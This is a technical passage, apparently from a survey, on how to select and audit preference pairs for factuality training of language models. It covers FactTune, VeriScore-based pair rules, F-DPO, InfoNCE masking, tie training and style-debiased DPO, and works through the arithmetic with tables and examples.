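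Sampling also tends to select useful positives, because a correct answer that the model sometimes produces resembles the MaybeKnown facts that Gekhman and colleagues found most valuable. The two answers in a pair also differ less in style than a human answer and a machine answer would, because the same model writes both. However, the earlier methods provide little direct evidence for this approach, since model-generated negatives added only about half a point to MixCL's scores.

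### FactTune

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) introduced FactTune in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. It applies the five steps and then trains with DPO. They sampled ten biographies per person and six answers per medical question, and used every pair with unequal scores for training. Ten biographies give up to 45 pairs, so 288 people yield up to 12,960.

"Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality" compares two ways of checking claims. The paper's version of FActScore uses a small Llama model to judge whether Wikipedia supports each claim. The other method needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns a claim into a question, such as "Where was Thierry Henry born?", and a language model answers it 20 times. A program groups equivalent answers, and the share of answers in the largest group becomes the claim's score. If 14 of the 20 answers are "Paris", the score is 0.7.

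This second check relies on calibration, the tendency of answers given with, for example, 70% confidence to be right about 70% of the time. Calibration holds on average over many claims, not for each one. If the model wrongly says "Montreal" all 20 times, the claim still scores 1, so the method can remove guesses but not errors the model makes consistently.

The version published in 2024 tested the trained models on 125 people and 100 medical questions. These are its results for Llama-2-7B, with claims counted per answer. Meta trained the chat model on human preferences.

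| Training | Biographies: correct | Biographies: false | Medical: correct | Medical: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 21.4 | 6.3 | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| Supervised only | 13.5 | 6.5 | 10.7 | 6.2 |
| FactTune, Wikipedia | 19.3 | 2.8 | 13.3 | 3.0 |
| FactTune, confidence | 11.7 | 3.5 | 12.9 | 5.3 |

Compared with the chat model, FactTune with Wikipedia reduced the share of false claims from 22.6% to 12.0% in biographies (a 47% reduction) and from 38.1% to 19.1% in medical answers (a 50% reduction). The paper's abstract reports a 53% reduction for biographies, but that figure is apparently the part of the original error rate that remained. The 2023 version reported reductions of 58% for biographies and 40% for medical answers, on smaller test sets.

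Choosing pairs by checking answers against Wikipedia worked better than choosing them by the model's confidence, particularly for biographies, where the model trained on confidence-scored pairs also produced fewer correct claims than the supervised model. Confidence scoring still nearly halved the false claims in biographies, and it needs no reference text, so it is an option for subjects that Wikipedia covers badly.

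Since FActScore both selected the pairs and graded the result, the models might have learned to score well on FActScore without becoming more accurate. A human check in the 2023 version makes it unlikely that this explains all of the gain. Human raters found that factuality training raised Llama-1's share of correct claims from 58% to 85% in biographies and from 66% to 84% in medical answers. The style also changed, and in the 2024 version GPT-4 preferred the fluency of the Wikipedia-trained model to that of the supervised one in only 33 of 100 samples.

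The results of Tian and colleagues complicate the lesson about on-policy data, because they trained Llama-2 models on answers sampled from Llama-1-7B. False claims in biographies still fell more for Llama-2 than for Llama-1, by 57% against 43% relative to supervised training. The pipeline includes supervised training on all the sampled answers before DPO, which would have made Llama-1's answers fairly probable under Llama-2. That probability may matter more than which model generated the answers.

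### Later checkers and stricter pairs

Later work keeps the sampling and ranking but changes the rest. *Mask-DPO* (2025), which uses FactTune as a baseline, trains Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with labels from ANAH-v2. That model marks factuality within an answer instead of giving the whole answer one score. The finer labels address a weakness of FactTune's pairing rule, which makes an answer that is 82% correct a rejected response whenever another is 90% correct.

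*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) replaces FActScore with VeriScore, which extracts only verifiable claims. VeriScore covers more subjects because it looks for evidence with Google Search instead of in Wikipedia alone. Like FActScore, it measures precision much better than completeness, because nobody can list every fact that a good answer might contain. If all their claims are correct, an answer with one claim gets the same precision as an answer with fifty.

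This creates a problem for choosing pairs. Leaving out doubtful claims raises precision and also shortens the text, so the more precise answer is usually the shorter one. DPO can then learn to write less. Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers per prompt and accepted a pair only if it passed two tests:

$$p_c - p_r > 0.1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \left|1 - \frac{l_c}{l_r}\right| \le 0.1$$

Here $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the precision of the chosen and rejected answers, and $l_c$ and $l_r$ are their lengths. For each prompt, they kept the passing pair with the largest gap in precision, or dropped the prompt if no pair passed. About 4,000 prompts gave 3,700 pairs.

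In a hypothetical example, a model gives four answers to one prompt. Answer A has a precision of 0.90 and a length of 150 words, B has 0.82 and 290, C has 0.70 and 300, and D has 0.50 and 320.

| Chosen | Rejected | Precision gap | Length difference | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.08 | 48% | No |
| A | C | 0.20 | 50% | No |
| A | D | 0.40 | 53% | No |
| B | C | 0.12 | 3% | Yes |
| B | D | 0.32 | 9% | Yes, and selected |
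| C | D | 0.20 | 6% | Yes |

The rules select B and D and discard A, the most accurate answer, because it is about half as long as the others. FactTune's rule would have used all six pairs, with chosen answers averaging 222 words and rejected ones 308. DPO could then train the model to write shorter answers without teaching it any facts about Henry.

If A is short because the model left out what it didn't know, discarding it removes an example of the restraint one might want to teach. The rule doesn't distinguish such answers from ones that are merely brief. A looser limit on length would keep more of the restrained answers but bring back the incentive to be short.

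### Fixed pairs and online training

Chen and colleagues used these pairs as a baseline for online reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps generating new answers during training. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of answers to each prompt, here four, and scores them. It makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. GRPO therefore still compares better and worse answers, but it doesn't use fixed pairs, and the answers always come from the current model or a slightly earlier version of it.

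Both methods started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after supervised training had taught it to write out its reasoning before answering. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o judged the trained model's answer to be of better general quality than the original model's.

| Training | Precision (%) | Correct claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
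|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0 | 23.5 | – |
| Supervised | 55.9 | 17.5 | 51.0 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
| Supervised, then GRPO for precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Supervised, then GRPO for precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |

DPO with 3,700 pairs did as well as the main online model on precision. It also produced a slightly higher number of correct claims than the original model, so the length rule apparently worked. However, the DPO model lost most of its comparisons on quality.

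Most of this difference comes not from online sampling but from a bonus that the main GRPO model received whenever a judge preferred its answer to the original model's. Without the bonus, its win rate was 43.5%, 5.7 points above DPO. The bonus added the other 10.9 points. The rules for selecting DPO pairs included no test for relevance. One could be added, but Chen and colleagues did not try this.

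An example from their early experiments shows why it is needed. When asked who Leon Wildes is, a model replied that he is an immigration attorney and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and precise, but little of it was about Wildes.

The online reward also penalizes short answers, because it scores $F$ correct claims out of $T$ as $F/(T+1)$ instead of $F/T$. The added 1 prevents division by zero, but it also has the useful side effect that an answer with one claim scores only 0.5 if the claim is correct, while an answer with fifty claims, all correct, scores 0.98. This may partly explain why the online models wrote more.

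Checking answers during training requires a fast checker. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, and Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel on 32 high-end processors. DPO needs the checks only once, before training, so fixed pairs with an added relevance test look like a sensible choice for anyone without that hardware. All of these results depend on automatic judges, because human checking was too expensive.

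### When every sample is wrong

Ranking can only find answers that the model produces. If the model correctly names Paris as Henry's birthplace in 20% of its samples, there is an 11% chance that none of ten samples will say Paris. If the rate is 2%, that chance rises to 82%. When all the sampled answers say Montreal, both answers in every pair contain the error, so DPO has no correct birthplace to contrast with it.

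A model that lacks most of the facts produces little accurate text to select from. The difference in results between two experiments on biographies fits this, although the experiments also differ in other ways. Tian and colleagues used well-known people, about whom the supervised Llama-2 made 13.5 correct and 6.5 false claims. On the biographies Lin and colleagues used, a supervised model of the same size made far more false claims than correct ones, and DPO on ranked pairs of its own text removed only about one false claim in twenty.

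A positive can also be mostly false even when its precision is higher than the negative's. For example, an answer with a precision of 0.35, meaning that nearly two thirds of its claims are false, passes both of Chen and colleagues' tests when paired with an answer of similar length and a precision of 0.15. Training on this pair may reinforce any false claims that appear only in the positive.

*OViP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which trains vision-language models, guards against this with absolute score thresholds. The method samples 16 answers to each question about an image and requires the positive to score above one threshold and the negative below another. The gap between the two scores must also exceed twice the standard deviation of all 16. If all the samples are poor, the method uses a reference answer as the positive.

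This fallback is reasonable for images, because the image gives the model evidence for the reference answer. For the question about the obscure goalkeeper's birthplace, "I don't know" would be the safer positive example.

### Can DPO learn an answer the model would not give?

The strongest theoretical case for on-policy pairs comes from Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*. DPO has the same ideal solution as maximizing a reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from its reference:

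$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

If the reference model's probability for an answer approaches zero while the trained model's stays fixed above zero, the divergence between the two models grows without limit. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO can never learn such an answer.

"Never" is too strong for real language models, which give every possible text a probability above zero. If an answer has a reference probability of $e^{-100}$, raising it to 1% produces a divergence of about 0.94, and raising it to 50% produces about 49. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalties are 0.09 and 4.9, which a large enough reward could outweigh. A probability of $e^{-100}$ is not unusual, because a 200-token answer with a typical probability of 0.6 per token is about that improbable, even if the model has just written it. Yang and colleagues define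 on-policy by a simple threshold on the probability of a whole answer, so their definition does not separate the model's own long answers from text from other sources.

Their argument about the gradient is more convincing. DPO weights each pair by the relative change in its answers' probabilities. If training raises the chosen answer's probability from $e^{-100}$ to $e^{-50}$ and leaves the rejected answer's unchanged, then $\Delta$ is 50, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the pair's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.007. The pair then has almost no effect on training, even though the model is still extremely unlikely to write the chosen answer.

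Their remedy, OPA-DPO, changes the model before DPO begins. The model describes an image, GPT-4V corrects the errors with as few changes as possible, and supervised training on the corrected and reference descriptions makes both more probable. DPO then uses the resulting model as its starting point and reference model. The pairs therefore include an expert's corrections and are still likely under the model. This approach resembles FactTune's training of Llama-2 on Llama-1's answers.

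### Tests of on-policy pairs

Comparisons of existing vision-language methods seem to favour sampling heavily. Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, collected results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on two image-description tests. The figures are percentages of responses with a hallucination.

| Method | Source of the pairs | Object HalBench | AMBER |
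|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 51.3 | 36.8 |
| HALVA | Errors inserted into correct text | 41.3 | 33.3 |
| POVID | Errors inserted into correct text | 31.6 | 28.7 |
| HA-DPO | Model's answers and corrections | 39.0 | 30.9 |
| RLAIF-V | Two of the model's own answers | 8.6 | 15.8 |
| OPA-DPO | Corrections, after supervised training | 8.6 | 13.7 |
| ViPSy | Model's own answers, sampled with hints | 4.0 | 9.6 |

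The gap is large, but these methods also differ in their data, judges and amount of training. Corrected text can evidently work well too. On the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, HSA-DPO, which trains on corrected answers, reached 5.0% and 12.2%, close to the 3.3% and 11.9% of SENTINEL, which samples from the model.

Some of the improvement also comes from mentioning fewer objects. Liu and colleagues found that the original 7B model mentioned 50.0% of the objects in AMBER's images, compared with 45.2% after OPA-DPO training. OPA-DPO also lowered scores on four tests of general ability by a total of 11.8 points. In Liu and colleagues' own experiments, renewing the pairs from the updated model gave no benefit over fixed pairs. With renewed pairs, 3.9% of the objects mentioned were absent from the image, compared with 3.7% for ordinary DPO, and coverage differed by no more than 0.2 points. OViP did better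 overall, but it also trains on pairs of images, so we can't credit the gain to fresh answers alone.

ViPSy, Nam and Jeong's method, shows that results for images may differ widely from results for facts. It gives the model a list of objects that are probably in the picture, samples descriptions with this hint, and trains without it. Lin and colleagues tried a similar idea, using retrieved documents to write the positives, but this produced their least factual model. One likely reason is that the hint only points to what the model can already see in the image, whereas the documents contain facts that the trained model has no access to. ViPSy also uses the hint for both answers in each pair, while Lin and colleagues used documents only for the positives.

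Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that a DPO step leaves the probability of an answer unchanged if the answer never appears in the data. The proof ignores the weights that answers share in a real network. In their experiment, training on a single pair also raised the probability of an unsampled answer similar in meaning to the chosen one. Still, the result suggests that training on pairs about one set of errors may not correct another.

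They then tested better sampling on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They replaced the chosen answers in a general preference dataset with the best of several samples from the model. Training on the new data won 52.7% of comparisons against training on the original data. A second round won 52.1% against the first and 58.6% against the original. These gains are small, and the second-round model had an advantage in the last comparison because it had more training. A reward model picked the best answers, so the experiment measures general quality, not factuality.

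*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), however, found that whether on-policy or off-policy pairs work better depends on the model and the stage of training. It trained three models in two rounds, trying every order of the two kinds of pairs. On-policy pairs were more effective throughout for Llama-3, but only after a round of off-policy training for Zephyr. For Phi-2, off-policy pairs were more effective throughout. The paper proposes that a model first needs outside examples of good answers and benefits from its own only later. That order would fit the supervised stage in FactTune and OPA-DPO, though the paper studied general alignment rather than factuality.

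*SIMPLEMIX* (2025) finds that on-policy and off-policy data complement each other, and that on-policy pairs help mainly on tasks with objectively right answers, such as mathematics. Factual questions also have right answers, but extra sampling helps less with them. A model can work out a math problem it has never seen, so more samples may eventually include the solution. More samples about the goalkeeper will produce more French towns, and will include the right one, Lens, only by chance.

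## Finding pairs with wrong labels or misleading differences in style

A pair can mislead a model if its label is wrong, because training then lowers the probability of a true answer. It can also mislead the model if the two answers differ in length, tone or author as well as in truth, because the model can learn to tell them apart by those differences instead.

A pair can have both a wrong label and a misleading difference in style. Yamamoto and Kawahara, whose DPO training lowered a model's accuracy on questions about 265 articles, print an example. The question is how the last man on Earth responds to the Chrysler Building in a ruined city, and the right option is C. Both answers give C, but the chosen one is 76 words long and the rejected one is 116. DPO on this pair can only teach the model to prefer the wording of the chosen answer.

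### Checking the labels

The most reliable audit is to have a person check a random sample of pairs against a trustworthy source. A small sample gives only a rough estimate. If 10 of 200 pairs are wrong, the true error rate probably lies between 3% and 9%. False negatives are probably most common among the hardest pairs, so a second sample should come from those.

A judge can check every pair, but its verdict depends on the evidence it has. Yamamoto and Kawahara had GPT-5-mini score the same 26,291 multiple-choice pairs twice. It rated about 11% of the rejected answers as wrong when it saw only the question and the two answers, and about 33% when it also saw the article, partly because the article let it catch errors in details that the chosen answer left out.

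The higher figure may count some correct answers as wrong because their wording differs from the article's. The second prompt also told the judge to consider whether an answer used the article's key phrases, and a further factor lowered the score of answers that shared few word sequences with the article. A hand-checked sample could settle this, but Yamamoto and Kawahara did not check the scores by hand.

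### Checking for differences in style

Length is the easiest feature to audit. In the multiple-choice pairs of Yamamoto and Kawahara, the chosen answers average 61 words and the rejected ones 135, and the rejected answer is longer in 98.1% of pairs. A rule that always picks the shorter answer would be right almost every time without using the content. In their second dataset, the averages are 3 and 7 words, about the same ratio, but the rejected answer is longer in only 57.3% of pairs. An audit should therefore report how often the rejected answer is longer, as well as the average lengths.

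A broader audit trains a small classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones by style alone. A program first replaces every name, number and date with a placeholder. The two sentences about Thierry Henry then both read "PERSON was born in CITY", and the classifier can only guess. If it picks the chosen answer in 90% of unseen pairs, the chosen and rejected answers differ in style, and DPO can learn that difference too. On 1,000 unseen pairs, guessing would usually score between 47% and 53%. A score slightly above this range does not prove a difference in style, because some facts, such as "herbivore", are not names, numbers or dates and so remain in the text.

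Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, did a related audit of training data for retrievers, the models that find documents for a search query. They took 2,000 queries, each with one relevant passage, fifteen irrelevant passages retrieved from the document collection, and three that a language model had written as hard negatives. They then clustered the embeddings of all these texts. About 24% of the generated passages fell into clusters made up only of generated passages, while no other type of text formed clusters of its own. The passages in those clusters were more often generic background text or off topic. The only label this audit requires is the source of each text, so it also suits factual pairs with generated negatives.

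### Swapping pairs whose preferred answer is false

Many labels in general preference data are wrong for factuality training, because people and judges often prefer a fluent false answer to a plain correct one. For a question about Australia's capital, they may prefer a confident sentence about Sydney, "its largest and most iconic city", to the single word "Canberra".

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) corrects wrongly labeled pairs with a method called F-DPO. GPT-4o-mini first labels each answer as factual or hallucinated. If the chosen answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. If both answers have the same label, F-DPO leaves the pair unchanged and applies standard DPO.

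The second part of the method applies to pairs with a factual chosen answer and a hallucinated rejected one. It subtracts a margin $\lambda$ from $\Delta$, the amount by which training has widened the gap between the two log-probabilities:

$$L = -\log\sigma\bigl(\beta(\Delta - \lambda)\bigr)$$

The training data came from Skywork, a general preference dataset. Chaduvula and colleagues added false answers by instructing a model to insert two or three subtle errors into correct ones. After balancing and swapping, they had 45,000 pairs. Only the rejected answer was hallucinated in 20,000 pairs, both answers were factual in 15,000, and both were hallucinated in 10,000.

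### What a margin of 100 does

Chaduvula and colleagues recommend a margin of 100 but give no value for $\beta$. The calculation here assumes 0.1, the default in the original DPO paper. The weight of a pair in the gradient changes from $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ to $\sigma(\beta(\lambda-\Delta))$, with these results:

| Widening of the gap, Δ | Weight in standard DPO | Weight with a margin of 100 |
|---|---|---|
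| 0 | 0.50 | 0.99995 |
| 22 | 0.10 | 0.9996 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.50 |

The margin doubles a pair's weight at the start of training, but its larger effect is that the weight hardly falls as the gap widens. In standard DPO, a pair has lost most of its influence once $\Delta$ reaches 22. With the margin, it keeps almost full influence until the ratio of the two probabilities has grown by a factor of more than $e^{50}$. With a $\beta$ of 0.01, the initial weight would be 0.73, but it would not fall to 0.5 until $\Delta$ reached 100.

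When the weight stays near 1, DPO comes close to simply raising the log-probability of one answer and lowering that of the other without limit. Rafailov and colleagues tried this simpler method as a baseline and got strings of repeated words. Chaduvula and colleagues' seven models did not break down this way, and the judge rated all of them more helpful on held-out prompts than before training. A low learning rate, the 25,000 pairs without a margin, or both may have protected them. With such a large margin, it is still worth checking for repetition and for a falling probability of the chosen answers.

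### Results of F-DPO

Chaduvula and colleagues compared models before training, after standard DPO, and after F-DPO. They also tested the swap and the margin separately on five of the seven models. The table gives the hallucination rate, the share of answers to held-out prompts that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | Untrained | Standard DPO | Swap only | Margin only | F-DPO |
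|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.008 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.424 | 0.302 | 0.280 | 0.150 | 0.084 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.182 | 0.238 | 0.176 | 0.150 | 0.082 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.258 | 0.290 | 0.260 | 0.234 | 0.154 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.432 | 0.400 | – | – | 0.300 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.072 | 0.092 | 0.064 | 0.088 | 0.068 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.098 | 0.142 | – | – | 0.116 |

Standard DPO raised the rate in five of the seven models. Swapping alone lowered it relative to standard DPO in all five models tested, which is good evidence that wrong labels caused part of the harm. F-DPO's rate was lower than the untrained model's in every case except Gemma-2-2B, and that exception may be due to chance. The rates are all multiples of 0.002, which suggests about 500 test prompts, and a difference of 0.018 on that many prompts is well within the usual variation.

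The margin also helped without the swap, which the formula may explain. If the labels aren't swapped, a pair with a hallucinated chosen answer and a factual rejected one gets a margin of −100 instead of +100. With $\beta$ at 0.1, its initial weight is $\sigma(-10)$, or about 0.00005. If the code follows the formula, the margin therefore removes wrongly labelled pairs from training almost completely, and the "margin only" result reflects both this removal and the extra weight on good pairs.

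Pairs with two hallucinated answers may also do harm, because training on them raises the probability of a false answer. Chaduvula and colleagues found that leaving out these 10,000 pairs made three models slightly worse and two slightly better. For example, Qwen2.5-14B went from 0.008 to 0.024, while Qwen2-7B went from 0.082 to 0.062. These changes are too small and inconsistent to justify a recommendation to keep or remove the pairs.

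The gains on held-out prompts probably overstate the improvement in factuality. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training pairs and graded the results, although its grades correlated with human grades at 0.8 on a sample. It also gave a factuality score of 1 to an answer that complied with a request for help breaking encryption, and 9 to an answer that mostly refused, so its factuality score partly measures harmlessness. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general prompts, no model's hallucination rate changed by more than 0.02, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 0.017 to 0.030. Most models had little room to improve on that test because their rates were already low.

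TruthfulQA provides better evidence because its multiple-choice score does not involve a judge. On 500 of its questions, Qwen2.5-14B chose the true answer 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after standard DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO.

The labels may have introduced a difference in style. GPT-4o-mini labelled the training answers using a prompt that also counted vague or incomplete answers as hallucinated. A short correct answer such as "Canberra" could therefore be marked as hallucinated, and the swap might sometimes favour a detailed answer over a true one. Comparing the lengths of the positive and negative answers before and after swapping would reveal this.

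### Removing false negatives from InfoNCE

With an InfoNCE loss, you can drop a doubtful negative from the denominator and keep the rest of the example. This is easiest when you can identify the false negatives from the structure of the data.

Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay (2026), in *MoganBert-TR*, masked false negatives while training a Turkish embedding model. A search query can have dozens of relevant documents, and several may land in the same batch. Standard InfoNCE treats one of them as the positive and the others as negatives. Yılmaz and colleagues grouped the documents by query and removed the extra positives' terms from the denominator. They added a similar mask for labelled data such as product reviews. With three classes, about a third of the other examples in a batch share the anchor's class, so without the mask the model would learn to treat two favourable reviews as dissimilar.

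In the worked example for InfoNCE, the negative with similarity 0.85 produced a loss of 0.47. If that negative is a true statement, the loss pushes it strongly away from the anchor when it shouldn't, and masking it removes the whole loss. For factual training, the mask should cover every statement in the batch that correctly answers the anchor's question, including paraphrases. Yılmaz and colleagues also changed several other things and did not test the masks separately, so their scores do not show how much masking helps.

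A debiased contrastive loss is an alternative when nobody knows which negatives are false. It corrects their average effect. Let $\eta$ be the estimated share of correct statements among the negatives. Each negative contributes a term $e^{s/\tau}$ to the denominator. If $M$ is the average term over all the negatives, $P$ the average for correct statements and $N$ the average for genuinely false ones, then

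$$M = \eta P + (1-\eta)N, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N = \frac{M - \eta P}{1-\eta}$$

The loss then replaces the original sum with $N$ times the number of negatives. Suppose a batch has 100 negatives and the temperature is 0.1. Ten are true statements with similarity 0.85, and ninety are false ones with similarity 0.1. The average term is about 494, and the ten true statements account for nearly all of it. With $\eta$ at 0.1 and the correct value of 4,915 for $P$, the formula gives an $N$ of about 2.7, which equals the term for each false statement.

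In practice, one has to estimate $P$ from the known positives. If the only known positive has similarity 0.9, the estimate is 8,103 and $N$ is about −350, which is impossible, so the loss also needs a lower limit for $N$. The correction is therefore sensitive to both estimates. It also doesn't identify which pairs are faulty, so masking is better whenever one can use a database or judge to check which negatives are true.

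### Negatives that a model can recognize by their source

Zhang and colleagues trained retrievers on the kinds of passage they had audited and showed that a retriever can learn shortcuts even when the labels are correct. They measured NDCG@10, a score out of 100 that rises when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

| Negatives | mMARCO-zh | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
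|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 66.5 | 54.5 | 76.7 | 53.6 |
| Retrieved passages | 68.8 | 55.9 | 77.2 | 56.8 |
| Generated passages | 0.0 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Retrieved and generated | 69.3 | 55.4 | 74.3 | 53.2 |
| CausalNeg | 71.8 | 57.2 | 78.2 | 59.0 |

Retrievers trained with only generated negatives almost completely failed. Every positive came from the document collection and every negative from a language model, so a retriever could separate them by source without using the query. Separating documents by source doesn't help in the test, where every document comes from the collection. Adding three generated negatives to fifteen retrieved ones reduced the score on three of the four datasets.

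Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop in scores to the model gradually learning to recognize the generated text. Early in training, a generated negative's share of the InfoNCE denominator was 1.34 times that of a retrieved negative. By the last checkpoint, the ratio had fallen to about 0.005. They also report that the generated negatives still produced a larger gradient than the retrieved ones at that point, and that this gradient interfered with training. This is hard to reconcile with the loss, which pushes each negative away in proportion to its share of the denominator. The drop in scores is therefore more certain than their explanation for it.

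The proposed remedy, CausalNeg, changes both the generated passages and the loss. A language model first lists the requirements that a passage must meet to answer the query. It then imitates the style of real passages to write one that violates a requirement, such as a passage about events in 2017 when the query concerns 2019. An additional loss term spreads out the similarity scores of the generated negatives and balances their total probability against that of the retrieved negatives, so that a passage's score is less indicative of whether it was generated or retrieved. On TriviaQA, the new passages alone scored 57.6, the new loss term with the original passages scored 57.1, and the two together scored 59.0.

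The improved passages also did better in the clustering audit, where the share in clusters of their own fell from 24% to 3%. But a retriever trained with only these passages as negatives still scored 0.1 on Natural Questions and 0.0 on TriviaQA. A retriever can evidently learn differences that clustering misses, so a good result in this audit does not rule out a shortcut.

Retrieved text tends to create false negatives, rather than the shortcuts that are common with generated text. As a retriever improves, more of the top-ranked passages treated as irrelevant are actually relevant ones that nobody has labelled.

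### Correcting for length

DPO is especially prone to learning from length because it sums log-probabilities over tokens. Suppose a chosen answer has 60 tokens and a rejected one has 135, and a training step lowers the log-probability of every token in both by 0.02. The chosen total falls by 1.2 and the rejected total by 2.7. The gap $\Delta$ grows by 1.5 and the loss falls, only because the rejected answer is longer.

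SamPO, a variant of DPO that Yamamoto and Kawahara used as a baseline, uses the same number of tokens from each answer in the calculation. Here it would use all 60 tokens of the chosen answer and a random 60 of the 135 in the rejected one. Both totals would then fall by 1.2, and $\Delta$ would stay at 0. The model still processes both answers in full, and SamPO draws a new random sample of tokens at every step.

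After training with SamPO, the model answered 57.3% of the questions about the 265 articles correctly, compared with 56.2% before preference training. Its answers also shrank from an average of 28 words to two, such as "Answer: C". Equalizing the token counts evidently doesn't stop a model from learning to write shorter answers. The chosen answers were still shorter than the rejected ones and had a different format. Limiting the difference in length when selecting the pairs addresses the problem before training, but it leaves other differences in style.

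### Tie training

A more general remedy is to teach the model that differences in style do not matter. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* introduced tie training for this purpose, and Moya and colleagues develop it further in *Selective Tie Learning*. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ in an irrelevant feature. For example, "Henry was born in Paris" and "The city in which Thierry Henry was born is Paris" differ only in wording and length. Tie training adds such pairs to the DPO data and picks the "chosen" answer at random.

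Random labels may seem to contain no information, but they counteract an existing preference. Let $m$ be $\beta\Delta$ for a tie, with the longer answer in the chosen position. If training has made the model favour long answers, $m$ might be 2. When the longer answer is the chosen one, the pair has a weight of $\sigma(-2)$, or 0.12. When the shorter answer is the chosen one, the weight is $\sigma(2)$, or 0.88. Each case occurs half the time, so the average push favours the shorter answer. In the simplified model with a fixed list of features, the average gradient for a tie is

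$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)d$$

where $d$ is the difference between the two answers in their irrelevant features. The gradient is zero when the model is indifferent between the answers, and it becomes stronger as the preference grows.

Training on ties for which $m$ is already near zero therefore wastes computation. Moya and colleagues first train a model on the ordinary pairs, compute $m$ for every tie, and keep the ties with the largest absolute values. They then train a new model on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties. This selection needs only the probabilities that the first model and its reference assign to each answer.

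They tested it by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on two artificial tasks. In the first, the model chose between two hotels. The better choice depended on price, distance, star rating and a fixed random term, but seven irrelevant details, such as the age of the building, also tended to indicate the better hotel in the training data. In the second task, the preferred answer was always the safe one, which usually contained more emojis. The test data reversed these correlations. The table shows accuracy on the test data after training with 500 ties.

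| Selection of ties | Hotels | Emojis |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| Largest absolute value of m | 92.1% | 68.4% |

The selection made better use of a fixed number of ties. However, Moya and colleagues knew which features were irrelevant and could change them with a program, as they did by deleting emojis. Making a tie for factual training requires changing an answer's style without changing any of its claims, which is much harder to guarantee. *Selective Tie Learning* leaves open how to construct reliable ties.

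### Style-debiased DPO

In the pairs that Yamamoto and Kawahara examined, the chosen response is always the prepared answer, and about two thirds of the model's rejected answers are also correct by their stricter score. F-DPO's swap would not affect these pairs, because the chosen answer is never false. Standard DPO would still lower the probability of the correct rejected answers.

Their method, style-debiased DPO, trains such pairs in the opposite direction. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the judge considers the rejected answer in pair $i$ wrong and 0 if it considers it correct. The loss for the pair is

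$$L_i = c_i\bigl[-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_i)\bigr] + (1-c_i)\,w\,\bigl[-\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta_i)\bigr]$$

The first term is standard DPO. The second has a minus sign in front of $\beta\Delta_i$, so it raises the probability of the correct "rejected" answer and lowers that of the prepared one. The weight $w$ is the value that makes the effects of style cancel.

To derive it, Yamamoto and Kawahara assume that $\Delta_i$ is the sum of a factual part $F_i$ and a style part $S$, and that $S$ is the same in every pair. At the start of training, the gradient is proportional to $-\nabla\Delta_i$ for a normal pair and to $+w\nabla\Delta_i$ for an inverted one. If a share $p$ of $N$ pairs has a wrong rejected answer, the style parts add up to

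$$-\bigl[Np - wN(1-p)\bigr]\nabla S$$

This is zero when $w = p/(1-p)$. With $p$ at one third, each inverted pair gets half the weight of a normal one.

The paper illustrates this with five pairs, two that differ in both fact and style and three that differ only in style. If each difference counts as one unit, $p$ is 0.4 and $w$ is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. The second row of the table, which applies the same arithmetic to filtering, is an addition to the paper's example.

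| Training | Total push on style | Total push on fact |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO on all five pairs | 5 | 2 |
| Standard DPO on the two factual pairs | 2 | 2 |
| Style-debiased DPO | 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0 | 2 |

Filtering may not be enough, as the second row shows. Dropping the pairs whose rejected answers are correct removes the label errors, but the remaining pairs still differ in style. In the multiple-choice data, for example, the wrong rejected answers average 146 words, compared with 61 for all the chosen answers. Filtering reduces the push towards the chosen style but adds nothing to counteract it.

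The judge's mistakes do more harm with inversion than with filtering. Suppose the judge missed a false rejected answer in one of the three "style-only" pairs. Style-debiased DPO then raises the probability of that falsehood, and the total push on fact falls from 2 to 1.33, whereas with filtering it would stay at 2. Pairs marked for inversion are therefore especially worth checking by hand.

The cancellation is exact only at the start of training and only if style differs in the same way in every pair. It also doesn't remove the second effect that Moya, Semendinger and colleagues describe, in which a feature gains weight because it correlates with truth across pairs. Tie training doesn't depend on a constant difference in style, but it only reduces the push on style from the ordinary pairs.

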